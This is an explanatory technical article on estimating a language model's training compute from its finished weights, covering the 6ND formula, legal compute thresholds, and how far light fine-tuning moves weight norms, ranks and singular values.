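# How far light fine-tuning moves a model's weights, and what that does to estimates of its training compute

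## What an examiner tries to read from finished weights

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers store in large matrices and set by training. They split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), run it through the model in batches, and after each batch change every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. They track progress by the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

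*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a family of models whose weights Meta publishes, divides training into pretraining (next-word prediction at massive scale) and post-training, which tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Post-training has since become more elaborate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning, where the model earns a reward for answers that a program can check. Here, "fine-tuning" means any further training of a model that has finished pretraining, and the "base model" is the model before that further training.

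Regulators and people who draft AI treaties often want to know how much computation went into training a model. The developer knows, but an examiner who checks what the developer has declared about the model may have only the finished weights, and must then estimate the amount from traces that training left in them. By then, the developer or someone else has very often trained the model a little further.

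### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training used, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense language model, one that uses all of its weights on every token, a short formula gives it to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin, which the appendix to *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on models of single-cell biology, works through. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a running sum, so the forward pass costs about two operations per parameter. Learning also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. The two passes together cost about three times the forward pass alone, hence six operations per parameter per token.

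For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports the same figure, but it may have used the same formula. Gopher, an older DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, is a better check. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP for it, while 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23, about 13 percent less. The formula leaves out some work, mainly the step in which the model compares the tokens of a passage with one another, and some developers avoid it for that reason. For example, *Apertus* (2025) counts operation by operation and reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, N has to be the number of active parameters.

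Llama-3-8B will serve as the running example. It has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained the family on about 15 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose someone fine-tunes it on a billion tokens, or several thousand books' worth of text. That takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Since N is the same for both, the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute is one billion tokens to 15 trillion, or one part in 15,000. Fine-tuning is "light" if it uses well under one percent of the pretraining compute, as this example easily does.

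The other number that matters throughout is D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find which combination of N and D reached the lowest loss for each compute budget. They found that the two should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 205 billion for one with 10 billion. They fitted this ratio to their own data and training recipe, and it can differ for others. Meta's own version of the experiment pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its flagship's compute budget, which is about 41 tokens per parameter.

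However, it often makes sense to train a small model far longer than the rule recommends, because a developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every day. Meta did this on purpose with the smaller Llama 3 models. Models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter are called overtrained, whatever their quality. The number of tokens per parameter varies enormously, as the table shows. The table's fourth row is an unnamed model from the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

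| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | D/N | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| "Model C" | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

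The models in the first three rows took about the same compute to train, yet the largest is 35 times the size of the smallest, so an examiner can infer very little about compute from size alone. Anyone who holds the weights can count them, which gives the examiner N in C ≈ 6ND. To estimate C, the examiner still needs D.

### Why the number matters, and who supplies it

Several laws now impose duties based on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then evaluate it, mitigate risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines add a lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for counting as a general-purpose model at all. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models above 10^26 operations. That total includes the original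 run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Proposals for international agreements set lower limits. One of them, cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23.

In practice, developers supply the figures. A provider in the EU estimates its compute before the large pretraining run begins and notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the compute threshold. It can choose any estimation method, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent. The treaty proposals also start from self-reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its scheme on self-reported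 uses of compute, then discusses how states could check them by other means, from devices attached to AI chips to whistleblower programmes. These checks matter because developers have an incentive to report less compute than they used. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that loose counting rules give developers a strong reason for "creative compliance", which means arranging a project so that much of its compute falls into categories that nobody counts.

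A developer might declare 4 trillion pretraining tokens for a model of 405 billion parameters. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European line. If the true figure were 15.6 trillion tokens, the model would be almost four times over the line. To catch this, an examiner would have to distinguish 10 tokens per parameter from 39. Under the proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP, a model of 8 billion parameters reaches the line at about 21 trillion tokens, or 2,600 per parameter. The examiner might then have to distinguish 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is below the line, from 2,600. This second comparison is much finer, and a useful method would need to work in both ranges.

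Light fine-tuning mostly falls below the thresholds in these rules. In the EU, the Commission treats everything the original provider does after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, so the provider's own fine-tuning adds to the compute total. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone else who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields notes that if the modifier neither knows that figure nor can estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. For Llama-3-8B, the one-third threshold is 5,000 times the compute used by the billion-token fine-tune. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the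 Commission bases its enforcement on them and gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce with fines. An examiner can therefore expect to meet models whose weights have changed since pretraining without anyone having had to declare themselves the provider of a new model.

The legal compute total also includes compute that a model's weights cannot record. The Commission wants providers to count the compute they spent generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. Providers may leave out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they used for distillation, which means teaching one model to imitate another, though Casper and colleagues would count that too. The finished weights provide evidence, at best, only of the training they went through. Even a perfect reading of D would therefore give the examiner only part of the legal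 total, though probably the largest part for most models to date.

### Signatures, and running them backwards

Call a quantity a signature if an examiner can measure it on the finished model and it varies with the amount of pretraining. In symbols,

s = f(N, D, recipe)

where s is the measured value and "recipe" stands for everything else about the training: the data, the tokenizer that cuts up the text, the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule, the regularization. The examiner measures s, counts N and wants D, so the task is to invert f. The trouble is that the recipe usually stays with the developer.

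Loss makes a convenient example because Hoffmann and colleagues wrote down an explicit f for it. They modelled the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would suffer, the second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, the third is the penalty for having seen finitely many tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that they fitted. With N known, the inversion takes one line:

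D = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

The estimate of D now depends on a small difference, the part of the loss that is due to limited data. For illustration, if β = 0.3 and this data term is 0.1, a measured loss that is too low by 0.02 makes the data term look like 0.08, and the estimate of D comes out 2.1 times too high. The same error with a data term of 0.5 would raise the estimate by only about 15 percent. Because the data term shrinks as D grows, the estimate is most sensitive to errors in the loss for overtrained models.

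The same reasoning holds for any signature. For small errors,

error in ln D ≈ (error in s) / (slope of s against ln D)

A signature is useful where it changes steeply with the amount of training and nearly useless where it flattens out. An error in s has the same effect in the formula whether it comes from measurement noise, a wrong guess about the recipe, or fine-tuning that shifted s after pretraining.

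A wrong guess about the training recipe can seriously distort the estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model stopped partway through a long learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than one with the same N and D whose schedule was planned to end at that point. They also got a lower final loss by replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, a close variant. The tokenizer affects how much text D represents. Llama 3's tokenizer packed an average of 3.94 characters of English into a token, against 3.17 for Llama 2's, so a trillion Llama 3 tokens held about a quarter more text than a trillion Llama 2 tokens.

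The standard method is calibration. The examiner measures s on reference models with known training histories, fits a curve, and uses it to estimate D for the unknown model. But the histories may be known only approximately. *Limite 1B* (2026), a paper on a small language model, had to estimate its competitors' compute from public reports and model cards, and the training stages included in each count differed by model. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, it assumed the 36 trillion tokens reported for the family's predecessor. Errors in such estimates carry over into the fitted curve.

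Three kinds of signature have enough research behind them to be worth checking. The first is sensitivity to damage. Rounding a model's weights to a few bits each, or adding random noise to them, raises its loss, and the rise tends to be larger the more tokens the model saw per parameter. The second is the spectrum of each weight matrix, a list of numbers from a singular value decomposition that give the strength of each independent direction in the matrix. The spectrum starts out as that of random noise and changes during training. The third is loss on ordinary text, either averaged or token by token, since a model that has seen more text predicts rare words and obscure facts better. An examiner can compute the spectrum from the weights alone but must run the model to measure the other two. One signature may fail while the others still work.

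All of them describe the model as the examiner receives it. This is usually a fine-tuned model, because people want assistants rather than raw text predictors. But a developer could also fine-tune a model to hide that its training broke a rule. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes a developer who may gain from breaking a rule on training but will do so only if he can still appear compliant. If fine-tuning could hide the violation, it might need only one fifteen-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining.

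Whether it could work depends on the two quantities in the error formula: how far a light fine-tune moves s, and how steeply s changes with D at that point. A shift misleads the examiner when it is large compared with the scatter that unknown training recipes already cause, or when it moves the estimate across a legal threshold. Most of the evidence on both quantities comes from research on other questions, such as how to compress models or why fine-tuning works so well.

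## How large weight updates are, and what shape they have

Fine-tuning can shift a signature only by changing the weights. If W is one of the base model's weight matrices and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight update is ΔW = W′ − W. An examiner may have only the fine-tuned model, and so be unable to compute ΔW. But many developers publish a base model along with its fine-tuned version, and researchers have compared enough of these pairs to show what ordinary updates look like.

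### Size

The relative update size is

ρ = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F

The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. So at ρ = 0.1, the typical change in a weight is a tenth the size of a typical weight.

Some researchers report the cosine between W and W′ instead. They treat each matrix as one long list of numbers and measure the angle between the two lists: 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. If a is the cosine between W and ΔW, then

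cos(W, W′) = (1 + aρ) / √(1 + 2aρ + ρ²)

In a matrix with millions of entries, an update unrelated to the old weights is almost exactly orthogonal to them, so a ≈ 0 and the cosine is about 1/√(1 + ρ²). An update of 9.8 percent gives a cosine of about 0.995, and one of 1 percent gives 0.99995. Small updates therefore barely change the cosine, though it is a good check on whether two models are related at all.

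Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured thirteen pairs of published models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Hugging Face's SmolLM2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. In seven pairs, the later model is an "instruct" version, tuned to follow instructions. For OLMo 2 1B, Altaf measured each stage of post-training separately, after finding that the obvious base checkpoint was not the real parent. In the last three pairs, the later model is a specialist that Alibaba trained much further on code or mathematics.

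| Update | ρ | Weights stored identically before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| SmolLM2-360M, base to instruct | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| SmolLM2-135M, base to instruct | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to instruct | 12.7% | 1.5% |
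| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training | 0.4% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.1% |

Turning a base model into an assistant moved the weights by 1 to 13 percent, and in OLMo 2 almost all of the movement came from the supervised stage. The cosine similarity between the base and tuned weights is at least 0.99 for all ten of these updates, but only 0.20 to 0.60 for the specialist models. If the two code models had received orthogonal updates of 89 and 92 percent, their cosines would be about 0.75, so their further training must have cancelled part of the original weights as well as adding to them. An examiner who had the base model could immediately tell the specialists from lightly fine-tuned models.

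Published figures for ρ are not always comparable. *GRRR* (2026), which covers 29 post-training steps, pools every matrix in the model into one norm, so the largest matrices dominate. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) computes ρ for each matrix and then averages. Its results also show that ρ is not always near 10 percent. For models pretrained on satellite data, ρ after fine-tuning ranged from about 0.14 to above 1. For one of these models, it was 0.14 on a marine-pollution task and 0.65 to 0.79 on a crop-mapping task. Ordinary vision models moved several times less. Turkoglu and colleagues suspect that pretraining gave the satellite models less reusable structure, but the two groups were fine-tuned on different tasks.

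These values of ρ can't be tied to a compute budget, because most developers do not publish the details of their post-training. Altaf's own fine-tunes are easier to estimate compute for. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M for three passes over roughly 1.8 million tokens, which is about 5 million tokens in total for the Qwen model. Even if Alibaba had pretrained that model on only 20 tokens per parameter, or 10 billion tokens, the fine-tune would have used 0.05 percent as much compute as pretraining.

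Altaf reports that on the Qwen model, 680 optimizer steps on Python code produced an update with an absolute norm of 6.3, and about 1,820 steps produced one of 10.1. The update therefore grew 1.6 times larger with 2.7 times the steps, which is close to growth with the square root of the step count, as in a random walk. The SmolLM2 runs approximately follow the same rule. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves a weight, has a more direct effect. A run of 570 steps at a quarter of the learning rate gave an update of only 1.37, about what the square-root rule predicts after dividing by four. This is a rough rule from a handful of runs, but if it holds more widely, ten times the steps would make the update only about three times larger, so the compute spent on fine-tuning is a poor guide to ρ.

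*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compared a released medical model with its general-purpose parent, matrix by matrix, and found that the update also spread through the whole network, with a structure across layers. The attention matrices, which let the model relate one token to another, changed most relative to their size. The MLP matrices, which process each token on its own, accounted for a large share of the total change.

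### Five ways to count directions

Two weight updates of the same size can differ in shape, with one concentrated in a few directions and the other spread across all of them. Researchers usually summarize this shape with some version of the rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix.

An update with m rows and n columns has a spectrum of r = min(m, n) singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, one per direction. The energy of a direction is its squared singular value, and its share of the total is pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ². The strict rank is the number of nonzero singular values. For real updates it is practically always r, so it isn't a useful measure. Altaf therefore compared five softer measures of rank, each as a fraction of r.

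The "made-up" column in the table describes a matrix with 1,000 directions, one of strength 10 and 999 of strength 1. The next two columns give Altaf's averages for an instruction-tuning update to Qwen2.5-0.5B and for pure noise of the same shape.

| Measure | Formula (before dividing by r) | Made-up | Real update | Noise | Update below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01 σ₁ | 100% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
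| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 99% | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 89% | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 11% | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ = ‖ΔW‖_F² / σ₁² | 1% | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

The made-up matrix shows why the measures disagree. All 1,000 directions clear the threshold of 0.1, so the threshold count is 1,000. The stable rank is the total energy, 1,099, divided by the strongest direction's energy, 100, which gives about 11. Both numbers are correct, but each measure in the table gives more weight to the strongest directions, and less to the many weak ones, than the measure above it.

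The real update has a milder form of the same shape. Its top direction holds 4.2 percent of the energy, against 0.6 percent for noise, and the remaining singular values fall off slowly. The threshold count of 97 percent suggests a diffuse change almost indistinguishable from noise, but the stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, which suggests a concentrated change. Altaf reports first concluding that the change was diffuse. The threshold is also arbitrary, and raising it from 1 to 10 percent of σ₁ widens the gap between the update's count and that of noise from 2 to 18 percent.

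The stable rank expected from noise can be calculated. If an m × n matrix has random entries with standard deviation s, its squared entries sum to about mns² and its largest singular value is about s(√m + √n). Its stable rank is therefore about mn / (√m + √n)², or a quarter of full rank for a square matrix. Altaf subtracted two random initializations of the same model and found a stable rank of 0.252 times full rank for square matrices, close to the predicted 0.25.

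All thirteen released updates show the pattern, with threshold counts from 91 to 99 percent of full rank and stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Noise is a weak baseline, though, because pretrained weights are also far from random. The base Qwen matrices have a stable rank of 17.8 percent. Altaf's updates to them have about half that, so on average the updates are more concentrated than the weights they change.

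### What the training data does to the shape

A developer might fine-tune a model to follow instructions, to gain a skill, or for no visible purpose, and it would help an examiner to know whether the shape of the update reveals which. Altaf tested this with controls that changed only the data and kept the model, the optimizer settings and the number of training tokens fixed. The runs used 10,000 instruction examples, Wikipedia text, Python code, or the same Wikipedia text with the words in each document shuffled.

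On Qwen2.5-0.5B the stable ranks were 9.7 percent for instructions, 9.3 for Wikipedia and 9.4 for code, and the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. On SmolLM2-360M the stable rank did vary with the training data. It was 2.5 percent for instructions, 2.0 for Wikipedia and 3.4 for code, which puts instruction tuning between the two ordinary kinds of text. Repeating the runs with another random seed changed each of these figures by at most 0.03 points. The amount of training also affected stable rank. Giving the code runs as many optimizer steps as the instruction runs raised their stable rank to 11.4 percent on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4.2 percent on SmolLM2-360M.

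Preference training gave an even clearer null result. Altaf used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the labels in a random half of them, which left no net preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the model trained on the real labels favoured the better answer 65 percent of the time and the control model 51 percent, which is chance. But the two updates were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3 and 5.5 percent. They also pointed in much the same directions. Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest directions of each update, where 1 means identical and random directions score 0.02 to 0.04. The real run's overlap was 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with a second run on real preferences.

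Training on text with scrambled words produced the most concentrated updates. On SmolLM2, a single direction held 21 percent of the energy, and the stable rank was 0.9 percent. Altaf tested whether this was because the model was learning to favour common words, but found the same tendency in the other runs, so the result remains unexplained. These are small models and short runs, and the preference control covers only one of them. Still, on this evidence, an examiner can tell from a concentrated update that somebody fine-tuned the model, but can tell very little about why.

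### Why so many weights appear not to move

The last column of the first table shows that over half of OLMo 2's weights did not change at all during its reinforcement-learning stage. This is puzzling if gradient descent adjusts every weight at every step. It happens mostly because of how developers store the weights.

Most published models use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits of each weight. The gap between neighbouring values that bf16 can store grows with the size of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that rounding erases any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement-learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only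 after about 26 steps in the same direction.

If the training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights (fp32), small changes add up there until they cross a rounding boundary. If it keeps only the bf16 copy, those changes are lost. Altaf's first round of experiments kept only the bf16 copy, and 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. The apparent update in those runs was an artefact of rounding. With fp32 weights, at most one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

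Miahi and Belilovsky found that each reinforcement-learning step left about 99 percent of bf16 weights unchanged in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, even though about 99 percent of the weights received a nonzero gradient. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared formats on one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. An optimizer step changed over 99 percent of the weights in fp32, 2.4 percent in fp16 (another 16-bit format, with more closely spaced values), 0.6 percent in bf16 and 0.07 percent in the 8-bit format fp8. In bf16, at least 98 percent of weights stayed the same at each step in models of up to 671 billion parameters.

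Over a whole training run, more weights cross a boundary. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined published models before and after training. They found 68.5 to 96 percent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. But they counted values less than 0.00001 apart as equal, which can miss real changes in weights smaller than about 0.001, where neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than that. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test equivalent to exact equality and found 36 to 92 percent unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest reinforcement learning figures, 36 and 38 percent, came from long runs on a varied mix of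 tasks.

The two groups also disagree about why most weights appear unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues credit training on text close to what the model would write anyway, which leaves most weights with no gradient. But when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity vanished, which is hard to explain if those weights had no gradient. Rounding in the storage format does not alone determine which weights change, though. Five runs from one base model, on different data and with different algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. The overlap in one layer was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When Zhu and colleagues scrambled the internal geometry of some layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. So the pretrained weights influence where visible changes occur, and the storage format hides many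 of the other changes.

An examiner who has the base model can learn little about how much training took place from the share of unchanged weights, because that share depends heavily on file format and learning rate. Rounding also affects the rank measures. Altaf simulated rounding for the OLMo 2 updates and found that only 13 percent of the directions in the preference update, and 3 percent in the reinforcement-learning update, were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce.

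### What "low-rank" can mean

Many people expect fine-tuning updates to be low-rank because of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that reduces the number of trainable parameters. LoRA freezes the m × n weight matrix W and learns the update as a product, ΔW = BA, where B is m × k and A is k × n. This takes mk + kn trainable numbers per matrix instead of mn (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with k = 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The method limits the update to a rank of at most 16, whatever the training data.

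Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the update as LoRA does, and it uses far more directions. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued a model's pretraining on code and measured the 90 percent energy rank of the update. After only 250 million tokens, it was 10 to 100 times larger than the ranks people normally choose for LoRA, and it grew with more data. They also noted that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gives a spectrum much like that of a fully fine-tuned one. Altaf's stable ranks qualify this, because the update may be far from noise even when the spectrum of the whole matrix looks unremarkable.

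A sparse update can still have high rank. For example, a large diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal is mostly zeros but has full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning updates that left most weights unchanged still had 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum rank, though some of that rank may come from rounding.

Yet a low-rank copy of an update can often preserve most of its effect. In *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, on eight language tasks and kept only the strongest directions of each update. With 128 directions per matrix, the average score was 89.0, against 89.4 for the full update. With eight, it was 86.2. Scores fell most on the two tasks with by far the longest training. Altaf ran a similar test on the instruct version of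 Qwen3-0.6B, using school arithmetic problems. Deleting the weakest 17 percent of directions, which held 1.1 percent of the update's energy, had no measurable effect. Deleting everything beyond the stable rank removed 59 percent of the energy and lowered accuracy by about four points, so at least some of the weaker directions matter.

*Behemoth* (2026), a study of overwriting facts in models trained on synthetic data, found that the measured rank of a full update was not a helpful guide to choosing the rank of a LoRA that would do the same job. Several updates of quite different rank produced similar behaviour.

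A LoRA update is literally low-rank, while a full fine-tune's update is low-rank at most in the sense that a few directions hold most of its squared norm or that a compressed copy performs well. This difference affects the weights an examiner receives. If a rank-16 LoRA changes a matrix W with 4,096 columns to W′ = W + BA, any input x for which Ax = 0 gives the same output as before, since W′x = Wx + BAx = Wx. Such inputs fill 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. A full fine-tune leaves no comparable set of inputs unaffected, because it changes nearly every direction a little and a few of them much more.

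## What a small update can and cannot change in the weights as a whole

An examiner who measures a signature on the fine-tuned matrix W′ needs to know how much a small update ΔW could have changed it. For several statistics of the whole matrix, such as its largest singular value, linear algebra gives an upper bound on the change. These bounds hold for every possible update, including one a developer chose deliberately, and depend only on the update's size, its rank or the number of entries it changes.

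### How far singular values can move

The ceilings on singular values follow from how well low-rank matrices can approximate W. If we approximate W by a matrix X of rank at most i − 1 and measure the error by the largest singular value of W − X, the smallest possible error is exactly σᵢ(W), the i-th singular value of W.

Now take the best X for W and use it to approximate W′ instead. The error matrix is (W − X) + ΔW. The largest singular value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest singular values, so the error is at most σᵢ(W) + σ₁(ΔW). Some other X may suit W′ better, so σᵢ(W′) is at most that large. Swapping W and W′ gives the same limit in the other direction, and the two together are Weyl's inequality:

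|σᵢ(W′) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(ΔW), for every i

No singular value moves by more than the strength of the update's strongest direction. To put numbers on this, recall that a matrix's largest singular value is its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of its stable rank. So

σ₁(ΔW) / σ₁(W) = ρ × √(stable rank of W / stable rank of ΔW)

For the instruct version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf reports an average ρ of 7.8 percent and average stable ranks of 17.8 percent for the base weights and 28.0 percent for the update. The ceiling is then about 6 percent of the largest singular value. SmolLM2-360M has a similar ρ, but its update is much more concentrated, with a stable rank of 3.9 percent against 14.0 percent for its base weights, so its ceiling is about 14 percent. Both ceilings are rough because they combine averages over many matrices.

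The limit on how far a singular value can shift is the same for all of them, so relative to their size it constrains the large ones more than the small ones. In the base Qwen model, about 9 percent of singular values are less than a twentieth of the largest. A shift of 6 percent of the largest value could reduce any of these to zero or more than double it. Statistics that depend on the smallest singular values, such as the ratio of the largest to the smallest, may therefore be unreliable.

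A companion inequality limits the total movement:

Σ (σᵢ(W′) − σᵢ(W))² ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F²

Dividing both sides by ‖W‖_F² and taking square roots shows that the relative drift of the whole spectrum is at most ρ. For OLMo 2's reinforcement-learning stage, this bound is 0.3 percent. Zhu and colleagues measured this drift in several Qwen models and found that reinforcement learning left the singular values almost identical to those of the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning clearly shifted them.

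Both inequalities apply only to singular values. The corresponding singular vectors can rotate much more, because directions with nearly equal singular values mix easily. The classical theorem on rotation limits this only when the gap between neighbouring singular values is large compared with the update. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, checked 9,840 matrices with LoRA updates and found that none met this condition.

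### How far a low-rank or sparse update can reach

The approximation argument also gives a ceiling based on rank. Suppose ΔW has rank r, and let X be the best approximation to W of rank i − r − 1. Then X + ΔW has rank at most i − 1, and it approximates W′ with the same error that X had for W, since the ΔW terms cancel. That error is σᵢ₋ᵣ(W). Repeating the argument with W and W′ swapped gives

σᵢ₊ᵣ(W) ≤ σᵢ(W′) ≤ σᵢ₋ᵣ(W)

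An update of rank r moves no singular value of a weight matrix by more than r places in the ranking. This result is called interlacing, and *The limit empirical spectral distribution of Gaussian monic complex matrix polynomials* (2020) lists it among its background theorems. The number of singular values above any threshold can therefore change by at most r. For a rank-16 LoRA on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the share of singular values below any given level changes by at most 16/4,096, or about 0.4 percentage points. *An Exposition on Wigner's Semicircular Law* (2019) proves the matching result for the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices.

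The limit holds however large the update is. A LoRA update could be a thousand times larger than the weights and still leave 99.6 percent of the cumulative spectrum unchanged. But the limit doesn't help with full fine-tuning, because those updates have nearly full rank.

Since real updates have a few strong directions and a long weak tail, the two ceilings work best together. Treat the update's k strongest directions as a low-rank update and the rest as a small one:

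σᵢ₊ₖ(W′) ≤ σᵢ(W) + σₖ₊₁(ΔW)

Altaf's figures for instruction tuning on SmolLM2-360M imply that the second-largest singular value of an update is roughly three quarters of the largest. Allowing the singular values of the weights to shift by one place in rank therefore lowers the Weyl bound on their change by about a quarter.

The number of entries an update changes limits how far it can shift the distribution of weight values. If an update changes k of a matrix's mn entries, only those k can cross any given value, so the share of weights below that value changes by at most k/(mn). Changing 10,000 entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix shifts the distribution by at most 0.06 percent. The limit is 8 percent for the reinforcement-learning run that left 92 percent of stored weights unchanged, and close to 100 percent for supervised fine-tuning, which changes nearly every weight. When the limit is this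 loose, the distribution stays similar because each weight moves only slightly.

### What one strong direction can do

A statistic that depends on the top of the spectrum can change drastically without breaking any of these ceilings. Take a square matrix with 896 directions and a stable rank of 160, which is the 17.8 percent average of the base Qwen weights. Now add a rank-one update along the matrix's own strongest direction, with strength equal to σ₁. The largest singular value doubles, and the squared Frobenius norm rises by 3σ₁². The new stable rank is

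(160σ₁² + 3σ₁²) / (2σ₁)² = 163/4 ≈ 41

which is about a quarter of the old one. The update has ρ = 1/√160, or 7.9 percent, the same size as the real instruct update. The Frobenius norm rises by less than 1 percent, and only one singular value out of 896 has moved. In a matrix 4,096 wide with the same proportional stable rank, ρ would need to be only 3.7 percent.

An update pointing in an unrelated direction can also reach the top of the spectrum. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* calls the result an intruder dimension: a strong singular direction in the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the directions in the base matrix. Xie and Alanwar worked out how strong an update must be to create one. For a square n × n matrix, their threshold is

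θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is a point just above the largest singular value. Every term of the sum is at least 1/z, so θ is never larger than z. The new direction therefore doesn't need to be stronger than the strongest old one. For a matrix of pure noise, θ works out at half the largest singular value, because the update adds to the noise already present in its direction.

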